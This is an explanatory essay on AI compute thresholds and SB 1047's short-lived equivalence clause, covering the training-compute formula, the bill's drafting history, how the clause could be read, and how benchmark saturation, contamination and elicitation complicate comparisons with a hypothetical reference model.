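# Benchmarking AI models against a hypothetical model at a compute threshold

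## What is an equivalence clause, and why would a law need one?

Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence impose duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A model to which the duties apply is called a covered model. An equivalence clause also covers any model expected to perform as well as one trained above the threshold. This is an unusual comparison for a law to require, because the model trained above the threshold may not exist. The main example is California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, which contained such a clause for four months. The governor later vetoed the bill.

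### Training compute

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training changes those numbers. To train a language model, a program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (about four characters each in English), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

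FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. The thresholds in this field are all set in total FLOP, and a developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or with fewer chips in a year.

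For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work done per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

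6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's team reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The formula needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. One model in its list, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, and its 17 trillion training tokens give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly place the model above a legal threshold of 10^25.

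A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

People disagree more about which operations to include. Developers train language models in two main stages. The first, pre-training, has traditionally been by far the largest. In it, the model processes trillions of tokens and learns language and a great deal about the world. Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that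 follows instructions, and it also improves particular skills such as coding.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting it would require constant re-measurement. European law counts both pre-training and fine-tuning. The European Commission also includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards.

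### Why lawmakers chose compute

The debate centers on two thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still uses that number.

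Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* also estimates that the chips would cost about $10 million at the lower threshold and $104 million at the higher one. The estimate assumes Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak speed, with 50% added for bugs and failed runs.

Legislators care about compute because it is related to what models can do. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls along a fairly regular curve, a pattern called a scaling law. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each link in this chain is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

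They defend it anyway, and I think the practical reasons they give carry more of the argument than the correlation does.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, because using tens of thousands of chips requires planning. A law can therefore impose duties early, such as protecting the model from theft, that would come too late if they began only once the model was finished. An outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the amount of compute without seeing the developer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

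Test scores also tend to rise with a model's development cost, but they lack the other two advantages. They are available only after training has begun, and outsiders find them hard to verify. A developer who wanted to stay out of scope could also make a model do badly on a known test while leaving its abilities intact. By contrast, a developer who cut compute while using the same methods would get a worse model. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter, followed by closer testing of the models it selects.

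### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold can catch a model that used a lot of compute but turned out weak. European law deals with this by letting the developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold can also miss a model that used less compute but turned out strong, and the equivalence clause is meant to cover such models.

The most general cause is that better data, designs and training techniques let a developer reach a given level of performance with fewer operations each year. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to greater capability over time.

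Post-training widens the gap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then improved in this way would perform about as well as an unimproved model trained with 10^26, though its developer had used only a fifth of the threshold amount.

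A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model keeps much of the larger one's performance, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the process as separating a model's capabilities from the original training run. The European Commission does not require a developer to count the compute that went into the larger "parent" model, so the total can leave out most of the computation behind a distilled model's abilities.

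Finally, a model can use more computation when it answers, by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and choosing the best. This computation is not part of training. Pistillo and Villalobos list it as one of four ways around a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model into a larger one. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats their list.

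In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected post-training to bring steady gains but not to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Their point still applies to a developer who hopes to avoid the law simply by training less, but it is a weaker reason to rely on a fixed compute threshold for years. The second International AI Safety Report, excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, which a count of pre-training compute captures least.

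Lowering the threshold as methods improve would also catch more developers, including ones with little money, and the number of models above the existing thresholds is already growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, which conflicts with lowering it to account for better methods. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update to the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

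An equivalence clause avoids the choice, at least in principle. It keeps the compute threshold where it is and adds a performance test to cover strong models that fall below it.

### What the clause has to specify

To apply such a test, a developer needs a model to compare with, a way to measure both models, and a rule for deciding when the results are close enough.

An amount of compute falls far short of describing the hypothetical reference model used for the comparison. By the formula above, a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on about 170 trillion tokens, and the two would perform differently. Performance also depends on the quality of the data and how thorough the post-training is. The year matters too, because later methods get more performance from the same compute. A clause can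 settle the year with a date anchor, meaning words such as "in 2024" that fix which year's methods the hypothetical developer used. Without one, the reference model improves every year and the clause becomes harder to trigger, even though the compute threshold hasn't changed.

Equivalence will usually be measured with one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as MMLU, which tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, or GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. A model's score depends on the test conditions. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift the results, and so can giving the model tools or more time to reason. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A fair comparison would need the same elicitation effort for both models, which is hard to arrange when one of them is hypothetical.

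A little targeted training can also raise a test score substantially. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems at the end of pre-training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K's validation problems by 24%, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. So a small model can close part of the gap with a large one on a single test, and a clause that relied on that test would overstate how similar the two are.

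The word "similar", or whatever word the law uses, also needs interpreting, because two models almost never get identical scores. One may be better at mathematics and worse at answering factual questions. Someone has to decide how large a shortfall still counts as equivalent and whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

An equivalence clause is close to an existing research concept, effective compute, which is the amount of compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a given model's performance. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that performs like a baseline model trained with 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. In effect, an equivalence clause with a date anchor sets a threshold on effective compute, with the anchor year's methods as the baseline. Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a regulatory measure and advised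 against it for the time being, because researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use or when to take it, and outsiders would struggle to check the result.

### One number to count and one to estimate

The recurring difficulty is that a developer can count its own operations but has to estimate the performance of a model that nobody has trained. In July 2024, while California was debating its bill, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning estimate that two public models had exceeded that level by April 2025. These examples are of limited help because the figures are outside estimates and each model reflects its own developer's data and methods.

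The alternative is to extrapolate from smaller models with a scaling fit, a curve that relates compute to loss or to benchmark scores. Meta's team did this for its own largest model and called forecasting the benchmark results a major challenge. The team said that scaling laws usually predict loss rather than benchmark scores, and that they can be noisy. Meta knew what it was going to build, but a developer under an equivalence clause would be forecasting a model with no maker, dataset or design. If the law's duties began before training, the developer would also have to forecast the performance of its own model.

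## What did California's clause say, and which model did it mean?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Before training a covered model, the bill required developers, among other things, to protect it from theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. Legislators rewrote the definition of a covered model several times before the bill reached the governor. The equivalence clause stayed in the definition until June 5.

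### The drafts

The bill's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on commonly used benchmarks. Industry best practices and standard-setting organizations were to guide that judgment.

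A second paragraph covered any model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but otherwise had similar general capability. The bill set no benchmark thresholds, so the phrase probably meant the score of a model trained with 10^26 operations. The paragraph stopped a developer from escaping the law through one low score, whether accidental or deliberate. It also made the definition vaguer, since no single low score could show that a model fell outside it.

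Read literally, the February text might not have covered later, stronger models. The phrase "in 2024" limited the compute test to models from that year, so a model trained in 2025 with 10^27 operations could have qualified only through its performance. If it was far better than any 2024 model, a lawyer could have argued that its performance was not "similar".

The amendment of March 20 addressed the last point by changing "similar" to "similar or greater". It also gave the equivalence clause its own paragraph, tied it to the amount of compute used, and removed both the provision on uneven models and the reference to standard-setting organizations. "In 2024" now appeared in both the compute test and the equivalence clause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) explained in a footnote to its analysis for an April 2 hearing that the phrase in the compute test was a drafting leftover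 and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The California Legislature's text of April 8 removed the phrase from the compute test and kept it in the equivalence clause.

The remaining "in 2024" is therefore hard to dismiss as another slip. The committee quoted the full clause, including the date, and explained that it would keep the bill applying to models powerful enough to cause critical harm as developers learned to train models more efficiently.

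| Version | Compute test | Equivalence clause |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar performance on common benchmarks, even if weaker on one |
| March 20 | Unchanged | Enough compute to expect similar or greater performance than a model trained above 10^26 "in 2024" |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 operations, in any year | Unchanged |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
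| September 3 (final) | As in June; from 2027, a state agency sets the number of operations | None |

Three more amendments in April and May did not change the clause. The Senate passed the bill, including the clause, on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

### Does the clause judge the model or its compute?

The spring wording, as it stood in the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has four parts:

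- The developer's compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected" to produce a certain level of performance.
- That level has to be "similar or greater" when set beside the performance of another model.
- The other model is one trained with "greater than 10^26" operations "in 2024".
- The comparison uses "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses.

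The last part and the word "similar" raise measurement problems, which the next section covers. The other parts also leave much unclear, starting with the developer's own model. The words "sufficiently large that" base the expectation on the quantity of compute. This could mean that only compute matters, so the clause covers a model if its compute would normally be enough to match the hypothetical reference model. It could also mean that everything known about the actual model matters.

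The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose that in some later year an ordinary developer needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the hypothetical reference model. One company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trains a poor model. Another uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP with unusually good data, and its model matches the reference. The clause covers only the first model if compute alone matters, and only the second if the model's actual performance matters.

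Both the grammar and the drafting history support looking only at compute. The February text had no link to compute. One was added in March, and courts usually assume that added words have an effect.

The clause's purpose weighs against a compute-only reading. The committee wanted to reach powerful models that fell below the threshold, but a compute-only reading would miss many distilled models and the developers whose models most outperform what is usual for their compute. The committee's summary of the definition also leaves compute out of the equivalence clause and refers only to a model with similar expected performance.

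The readings differ less before training, when several duties already applied, because the developer had no model to test and had to rely on its plans. But those plans also cover data and design, and the definition doesn't settle whether those count, or what happens if the finished model scores much higher or lower than the developer reasonably expected. The reading based on the actual model seems closer to what legislators wanted, although their wording supports it less well.

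### Which model above the threshold?

The clause is less clear about which model to compare against. It refers to "an artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many different models would fit that description. A rule for vehicles as fast as "a car with more than 300 horsepower" would have a similar problem. A heavy pickup and a racing car both qualify, and the rule could refer to either one or to something typical in between.

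To make the options precise, let R be the set of all models that developers could have trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and let S(r) be the score of a model r in that set on some agreed measure. A developer's model meets the clause if its score is similar to or greater than a bar B. There are three natural ways to set the bar:

- Minimum: B is the lowest S(r) in R, so matching any one of the models is enough.
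- Expected value: B is the average S(r), with each model weighted by how likely a developer would have been to produce it.
- Maximum: B is the highest S(r) in R, so the developer's model has to match all of them.

These can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Five competent developers each train a model with just over 10^26 FLOP, and the models score 35, 52, 60, 66 and 72 out of 100. The second and third rows of the table each add one model to those five, with all models weighted equally.

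| Models in the set | Minimum | Expected value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five competent runs | 35 | 57 | 72 |
| The five, plus a botched run that scores 5 | 5 | 48 | 72 |
| The five, plus a run with 10^27 FLOP that scores 85 | 35 | 62 | 85 |

If we count only the five competent runs, a model that scores 50 meets the minimum but not the expected value or the maximum. A model that scores 65 also meets the expected value. The table also shows that one failed run can lower the minimum a lot, and one very large run can raise the maximum. The expected value moves in both cases, but by less.

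The minimum is arguably the most literal reading, since a model that matches even a botched run performs as well as "an" artificial intelligence model trained above the threshold. But this reading is close to absurd, because a developer could spend 10^26 operations training a model on meaningless text, and the clause would then cover nearly every language model in existence. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, used the example of Falcon, a family of language models. If Falcon's makers had spent 10^26 operations on a model no better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, he thought nobody would want that model to become the standard. A court would probably agree, because such a low bar would defeat the bill's stated focus on the most capable models.

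If the bar were the maximum score in R, by contrast, the clause would have covered almost nothing for years, and it would have been very hard to tell when that changed. "Greater than 10^26" has no upper bound, so R includes models trained with 10^27 or 10^28 operations, as long as someone could have trained them in 2024. The bar would depend on how many chips a single developer could have brought together that year. Even with compute held at 10^26, nobody knows the score of the best possible model, because nobody has tried every combination of data and design.

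That leaves some version of the expected value. Mowshowitz took the clause to mean the result one would expect from a state-of-the-art training run of 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener's explanation of the threshold fits this reading too. In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee printed, he said that the average performance of models was predictably related to compute, but that performance on any individual task was less so. He was evidently thinking of a general trend, not of the weakest or strongest model someone might build.

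Still, calculating the expected value requires choices that the text doesn't make. An average over every run above 10^26 depends on how common very large runs are, and no one can know how common they would have been among models that were never trained. Reading "greater than 10^26" as "just above 10^26" is the obvious fix and a sensible one, but it adds a word that the Legislature didn't include.

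The average also depends on whose skill it reflects. A leading laboratory would get more from 10^26 operations than a newcomer would, and Mowshowitz's reading assumes the leading laboratory. The clause uses the phrase "state-of-the-art foundation models" only to describe what the benchmarks measure, and it does not require the hypothetical reference model to be state of the art. In the invented example, the bar would be 69 using the two best developers and 57 using all five, so a model that scored 63 would be well below the first bar and well above the second.

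Mowshowitz himself wanted the clause to say that the comparison was with what a developer could reasonably have expected to achieve with that much compute in 2024, and to rule out the weakest such model. He also suggested that legislators could add a comparison with the strongest model available in 2024 if they wanted one. That addition would have improved the clause, because the strongest available model is a real one that people could test.

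### What "in 2024" leaves open

The clause gives a year, 2024, but no day, which matters because training methods improve within a year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved between January 1 and December 31, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using the December methods would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using the January methods. Mowshowitz asked for a specific date and offered December 31 as an example. The clause also doesn't specify whether a training run that began in November 2024 and ended in February 2025 counts as a 2024 run.

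Legislators wrote this anchor early in the year it refers to, so they based the standard partly on methods that researchers had not yet published.

The clause also does not indicate whether the imagined developer of 2024 had a large private collection of code or scientific text, or only public web pages. Nor does it indicate how the developer would have divided its compute between a larger model and more training text.

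Post-training could matter more than the choice of day. By the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, a reference model that had only been pre-trained would set a far lower bar than a finished one. The bill can be read either way. Its definitions place "posttraining modification" after training is complete, which suggests that a model "trained using" 10^26 operations is the model before such changes. But the clause compares scores on benchmarks for leading models, and developers normally report such scores for finished models.

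The bill also left unclear what elicitation the hypothetical reference model gets, such as a calculator, a web browser or a thousand attempts at each problem. It defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a type of "machine-based system", and a system could well include the tools and instructions that help a model perform at its best. But elsewhere it treated a model combined with other software as a "derivative model", separate from the original.

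The equivalence clause doesn't indicate how hard a tester should try to bring out a model's capabilities. The drafters could have dealt with this, because they did so for another comparison in the same section. There, a model had a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it, which gives testers a rough idea of how much effort to make.

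### Did anyone train such a model in 2024?

A real model above 10^26 FLOP from the anchor year would make the comparison easier. In the spring, Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models were believed to have used about 10^25 FLOP. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in its analysis of the bill that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold. By July, no developer had officially reported exceeding it.

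The rest of the year is less clear. Kumar and Manning estimate that two public models had crossed the line as of April 2025. A model that was public by then could have been trained largely or entirely in 2024, so the answer may depend on whether the anchor refers to training or release. The clause uses the word "trained", so an unreleased model is relevant even if nobody outside the company can test it.

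If no developer trained such a model in 2024, there would be no lowest, highest or average score to compare against. The clause would then have no effect unless the reference model could be hypothetical. Mowshowitz thought the clause was obviously meant to work even if no developer crossed the threshold that year, which is one of the better arguments for reading it as a reference to what developers could have trained.

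If a developer did train such a model, its score would give limited information about the full set of models that developers could have trained. It would be an upper bound on the minimum score in that set and a lower bound on the maximum, but either could be far from it. It would also be a weak estimate of the expected value, because it would come from one company, which may have had an unusually good or bad run and may have used far more than 10^26 operations. A second model's score would help, but two would still be too few to estimate the average well.

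### The limited duty exemption

The same bill contained a second performance comparison, which used only real models. A developer of a covered model could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that the model was safe enough. Early drafts called this a "positive safety determination"; the April 16 text renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made clear that seeking one was optional.

One way to qualify for an exemption before training was to show that the new model would be weaker than an existing one. In the February version, the new model had to perform worse than the existing model on all the relevant benchmarks. By April 8, the new model's general capability also had to be no greater than the existing model's. The existing model had to be either a model outside the law that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had an exemption.

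The word "all" makes this route to exemption strict. Suppose an exempt model scores 80, 60 and 70 on three relevant benchmarks, and a developer expects its new model to score 75, 55 and 71. The new model is weaker overall, but it doesn't qualify by this route because its expected score on the third benchmark is one point higher. The equivalence clause was looser, at least as Mowshowitz read it. He took "general performance" to mean an overall judgment, and said he would have considered the clause too broad if a high score on any one benchmark had been enough to trigger it.

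The strictness makes sense because the exemption released a developer from most of its duties, so a mistake there could be more dangerous than one under the equivalence clause. That clause brought a model under the law, where its developer could still show that it was safe.

The exemption was also far easier to apply, because its reference model existed and anyone with access could run the benchmarks on it under any conditions. The developer still had to forecast its own model's scores, because it made the determination before training. Under the bill, a developer that made a wrong determination in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

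The two provisions didn't fit together perfectly. If a model was covered only because its actual performance matched that of the hypothetical reference model, its developer might have wanted to exempt it by comparing it with a model outside the law. That other model had to perform worse than the reference model, or the clause would have covered it too. To qualify, the developer's model would have had to score even lower on every benchmark, but then the clause shouldn't have covered it in the first place. This route could therefore help a developer whose model used more than 10^26 operations but performed poorly, or one whose model the clause covered because of its compute alone. A developer whose model was as good as the reference model would have needed to compare it with another exempt model or test it for hazardous capabilities after training.

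### The dispute over the clause

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had already said in February, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, that he liked what he called the "secondary extension clause". But an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and that its thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected that size was a poor guide to risk, since a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large, responsible one.

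The complaint about obsolescence is an odd objection to the equivalence clause, which was meant to keep the threshold from going out of date. The complaint about uncertainty was much stronger, and the committee largely accepted it, saying that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asking who would decide which benchmarks counted. The February draft had at least referred to industry practice and standard-setting organizations, but the March amendment had removed that reference. Wiener promised to work on the problem. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a forum post that considered the bill reasonable overall, also suggested simplifying the criteria for covered models.

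Neil Chilson, another critic, called the clause anti-competitive. By Mowshowitz's summary, Chilson believed it was meant to impose the same compliance costs on anyone who matched the big companies with a smaller model. Mowshowitz replied that the purpose was safety. He argued that legislators cared about advanced capabilities and used 10^26 operations only as the best available proxy for them, so developers of equally capable models should have the same duties. He accepted that regulation can protect large companies from competition, but expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what a developer spends on compute.

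Chilson was right about the clause's effect. Without it, a developer that found a cheaper way to reach the same performance would also have escaped the duties. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the danger comes from what a model can do or from what it cost, and Mowshowitz has the better argument on that point. His reply about compliance costs is weaker. Compliance may be cheap next to a $100 million training run, but it takes ten times as large a share of the budget for a developer that gets the same result for $10 million, the sort of developer the clause was meant to reach.

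Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, made a claim about the clause that Mowshowitz rejected as confused at best. But in the same discussion, Mowshowitz conceded that the text was technically ambiguous about which model was the benchmark, so he asked for clearer wording. His answer relied on what legislators obviously intended. That may well persuade a judge, but a developer deciding whether to start a training run would rather have the intention stated in the text.

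Jeremy Howard, who works at the AI company Answer.AI, made a broader objection. He warned that the definition of a covered model was too wide and could inadvertently make criminals of well-meaning developers. Mowshowitz answered that the definition probably covered no model then available, and that good intentions were no reason to exempt a developer from safety rules. In June, Howard (2024) argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the law should apply to AI systems, not models. He later added an update saying that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the original definitions were meant for systems. If so, the bill had a more basic problem than the equivalence clause, because it was unclear whether it was comparing models or systems.

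A benchmark tied to a fixed date covers more models as training methods improve. Supporters saw this as the clause's main strength, while critics saw it as a threat to small developers.

### The $100 million test

Wiener sided with the small developers. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on a town hall, quotes him saying "We're not looking to cover startups" and promising a "light touch". He announced at the town hall that the bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million.

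The California Legislature's text of June 5 made the change and deleted the equivalence clause. Developers would calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, and the $100 million would rise with inflation from 2026. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, attributes the amendment to worries that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the clause would catch smaller models with similar general capability, even if they did worse on any given benchmark. The concern about models that did worse on a given benchmark fits the February provision on uneven models, which had not been in the bill since March.

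The new definition was much easier for developers to apply. They could count their operations, look up a price and multiply, and no longer had to imagine anyone else's model.

Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change "The Big Flip". As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations each year, so the effective threshold rises. He cited a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halved. Under Clark's higher estimate of $104 million, the cost and compute tests nearly coincide. Better methods would also get more performance out of each operation, so the strongest model outside the law would improve for both reasons.

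Mowshowitz also suggested that the change might not matter much, because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million, and a smaller model that trailed theirs could often have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway. This reasoning holds only if one of the larger models would qualify for an exemption. After the June amendment, the exemption still referred to the benchmarks relevant under the definition of a covered model, although that definition no longer mentioned any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption entirely at its hearing on June 18, and the final bill did not include it, so his argument no longer applied.

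The committee also proposed a different way to keep the threshold up to date. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Under the California Legislature's final text of September 3, a state agency would have revised the number of operations every year from 2027. The agency could have raised or lowered it, whereas the equivalence clause could only add models to those above the threshold. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, so a powerful model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law until legislators acted.

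Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, almost four months after the equivalence clause was removed from the text. He cited concerns about which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

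## Which benchmarks would count, and what is a "similar" score?

SB 1047's phrase "benchmarks commonly used" leaves open which tests count. The words "in 2024" set the year of the hypothetical reference model, but the tests could be those common in 2024 or those common when a developer makes the comparison. The second reading fits the grammar better, but it means the tests keep changing while the reference model stays in 2024.

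### How benchmarks wear out

In 2024, announcements of new language models usually included scores on the same few benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, GPQA of graduate-level science questions, MATH of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval of 164 short programming tasks. Meta's Llama 3 paper, for example, reports that its largest model scored 87.3% on MMLU, 51.1% on GPQA, 73.8% on MATH and 89.0% on HumanEval.

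MMLU was already close to useless for ranking the best models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, but over the next two years they reached only 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The test is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum, and companies have stopped reporting it.

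If the hypothetical reference model would have scored 90% on MMLU and a regulator treated any score within four points as similar, GPT-4 would qualify, even though OpenAI released it two years before GPT-4.1. A clause that relied on MMLU would therefore cover many models much less capable than the reference model.

Frontier models also score near the maximum on GPQA. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, they all now score between 91% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version on which experts with doctorates in the field score about 65%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 94.6%, less than half a point ahead of the next two models, and a single question is worth about half a point. There is also little room for improvement on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software and has replaced HumanEval as the headline coding test. Claude Mythos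 Preview scored 93.9% on it.

A saturated test can still show that a new model is far ahead of an old one. In mid-2024, the leading models in Meta's comparison scored between 50% and 60% on GPQA, so a model that scores 94% today has clearly passed them. Models close to the reference model are harder to judge, because a test can only separate them from it if the reference model's own score is well below the maximum. Newer, harder tests meet that condition, but they didn't exist in 2024, so developers didn't report scores on them at the time. Someone would have to run the 2024 models that are still available on the new tests before estimating how the reference model would score.

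### Higher scores without a better model

Developers train models on text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model's training data may include the answers to a test. Researchers call this contamination. Meta's team looked for it in Llama 3 by searching the pre-training data for short runs of tokens that also appeared in the test questions. The team then compared each model's score on the uncontaminated questions with its score on the whole test. It estimated that 85% of HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, was contaminated, and that this had raised the largest model's score by about 14 points. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the figures were 41% and about 1 point. The amount of overlap is evidently a poor guide to how much it raises scores. The estimates are also rough, because the uncontaminated questions may be harder for unrelated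 reasons.

When comparing two real models, a tester can get around contamination by writing new questions, but a hypothetical model can't answer them. Its score has to be estimated from other models' published scores, which contamination may have inflated. A model whose developer carefully removed test questions from its training data would then look weaker against the hypothetical model than it should, and one whose developer was careless would look stronger. Testers can fix this by running the other models on new questions and basing the estimate on those results, but only while somebody still has those models.

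Developers can also tune a model to a test by training it on similar problems, without copying any of the test's questions. The 24% gain that Meta's small Llama model made on GSM8K came from this kind of training, and the largest model gained almost nothing. If that pattern is typical, tuning raises scores most for the small models that an equivalence clause is supposed to assess.

Elicitation changes scores even when the model stays the same. Meta ran MMLU in two ways. In one, the model saw five solved examples before answering. In the other, it saw no examples but reasoned step by step before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, beat the largest Llama model by 89.9% to 87.3% with the first method and lost by 88.3% to 88.6% with the second. A regulator comparing the two models on MMLU would rank them differently depending on the prompt.

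Extra computation at test time can have a much larger effect. If a model solves each problem in a set with probability p, and something can check its answers reliably, then its chance of solving a problem within k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its expected score is 30% with one attempt and 83% with five, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Real gains are smaller because the model can't solve some problems no matter how many times it tries. For programming tasks, where automatic tests can check the answers, a developer could report either score and describe it accurately.

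The clause specified none of these conditions. A usable version would at least have to set a limit on computation per question, state which tools are allowed, and apply the same conditions to the estimate of the reference model's score.

### Any benchmark, all of them, or an average

After settling the tests and conditions, a developer still needs a rule for combining the results. Meta's paper provides two real models to use as an example. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands in for the hypothetical reference model, and the question is whether the clause covers the largest Llama 3 model.

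| Benchmark | Llama 3, 405 billion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five examples | 87.3 | 89.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA | 51.1 | 59.4 | −8.3 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 71.1 | +2.7 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 92.0 | −3.0 |
| Average | 75.3 | 78.1 | −2.8 |

The same scores support opposite verdicts:

| Rule for coverage | Result | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the reference on any benchmark | Llama leads on MATH | Yes |
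| Match it on all benchmarks | Llama trails on three | No |
| Average within 3 points | Llama trails by 2.8 | Yes |
| Average within 2 points | Llama trails by 2.8 | No |

The "any" and "all" rules also depend heavily on how many tests are in common use. Suppose two models have equal general ability, and the developer's model has an independent 50% chance of at least matching the other on each test. With four tests, it has a 94% chance of matching on at least one and a 6% chance of matching on all four. With ten tests, the figures are 99.9% and 0.1%. Scores on different tests are correlated, so the real effect is weaker but in the same direction. Under either rule, a popular new benchmark would change the scope of the law.

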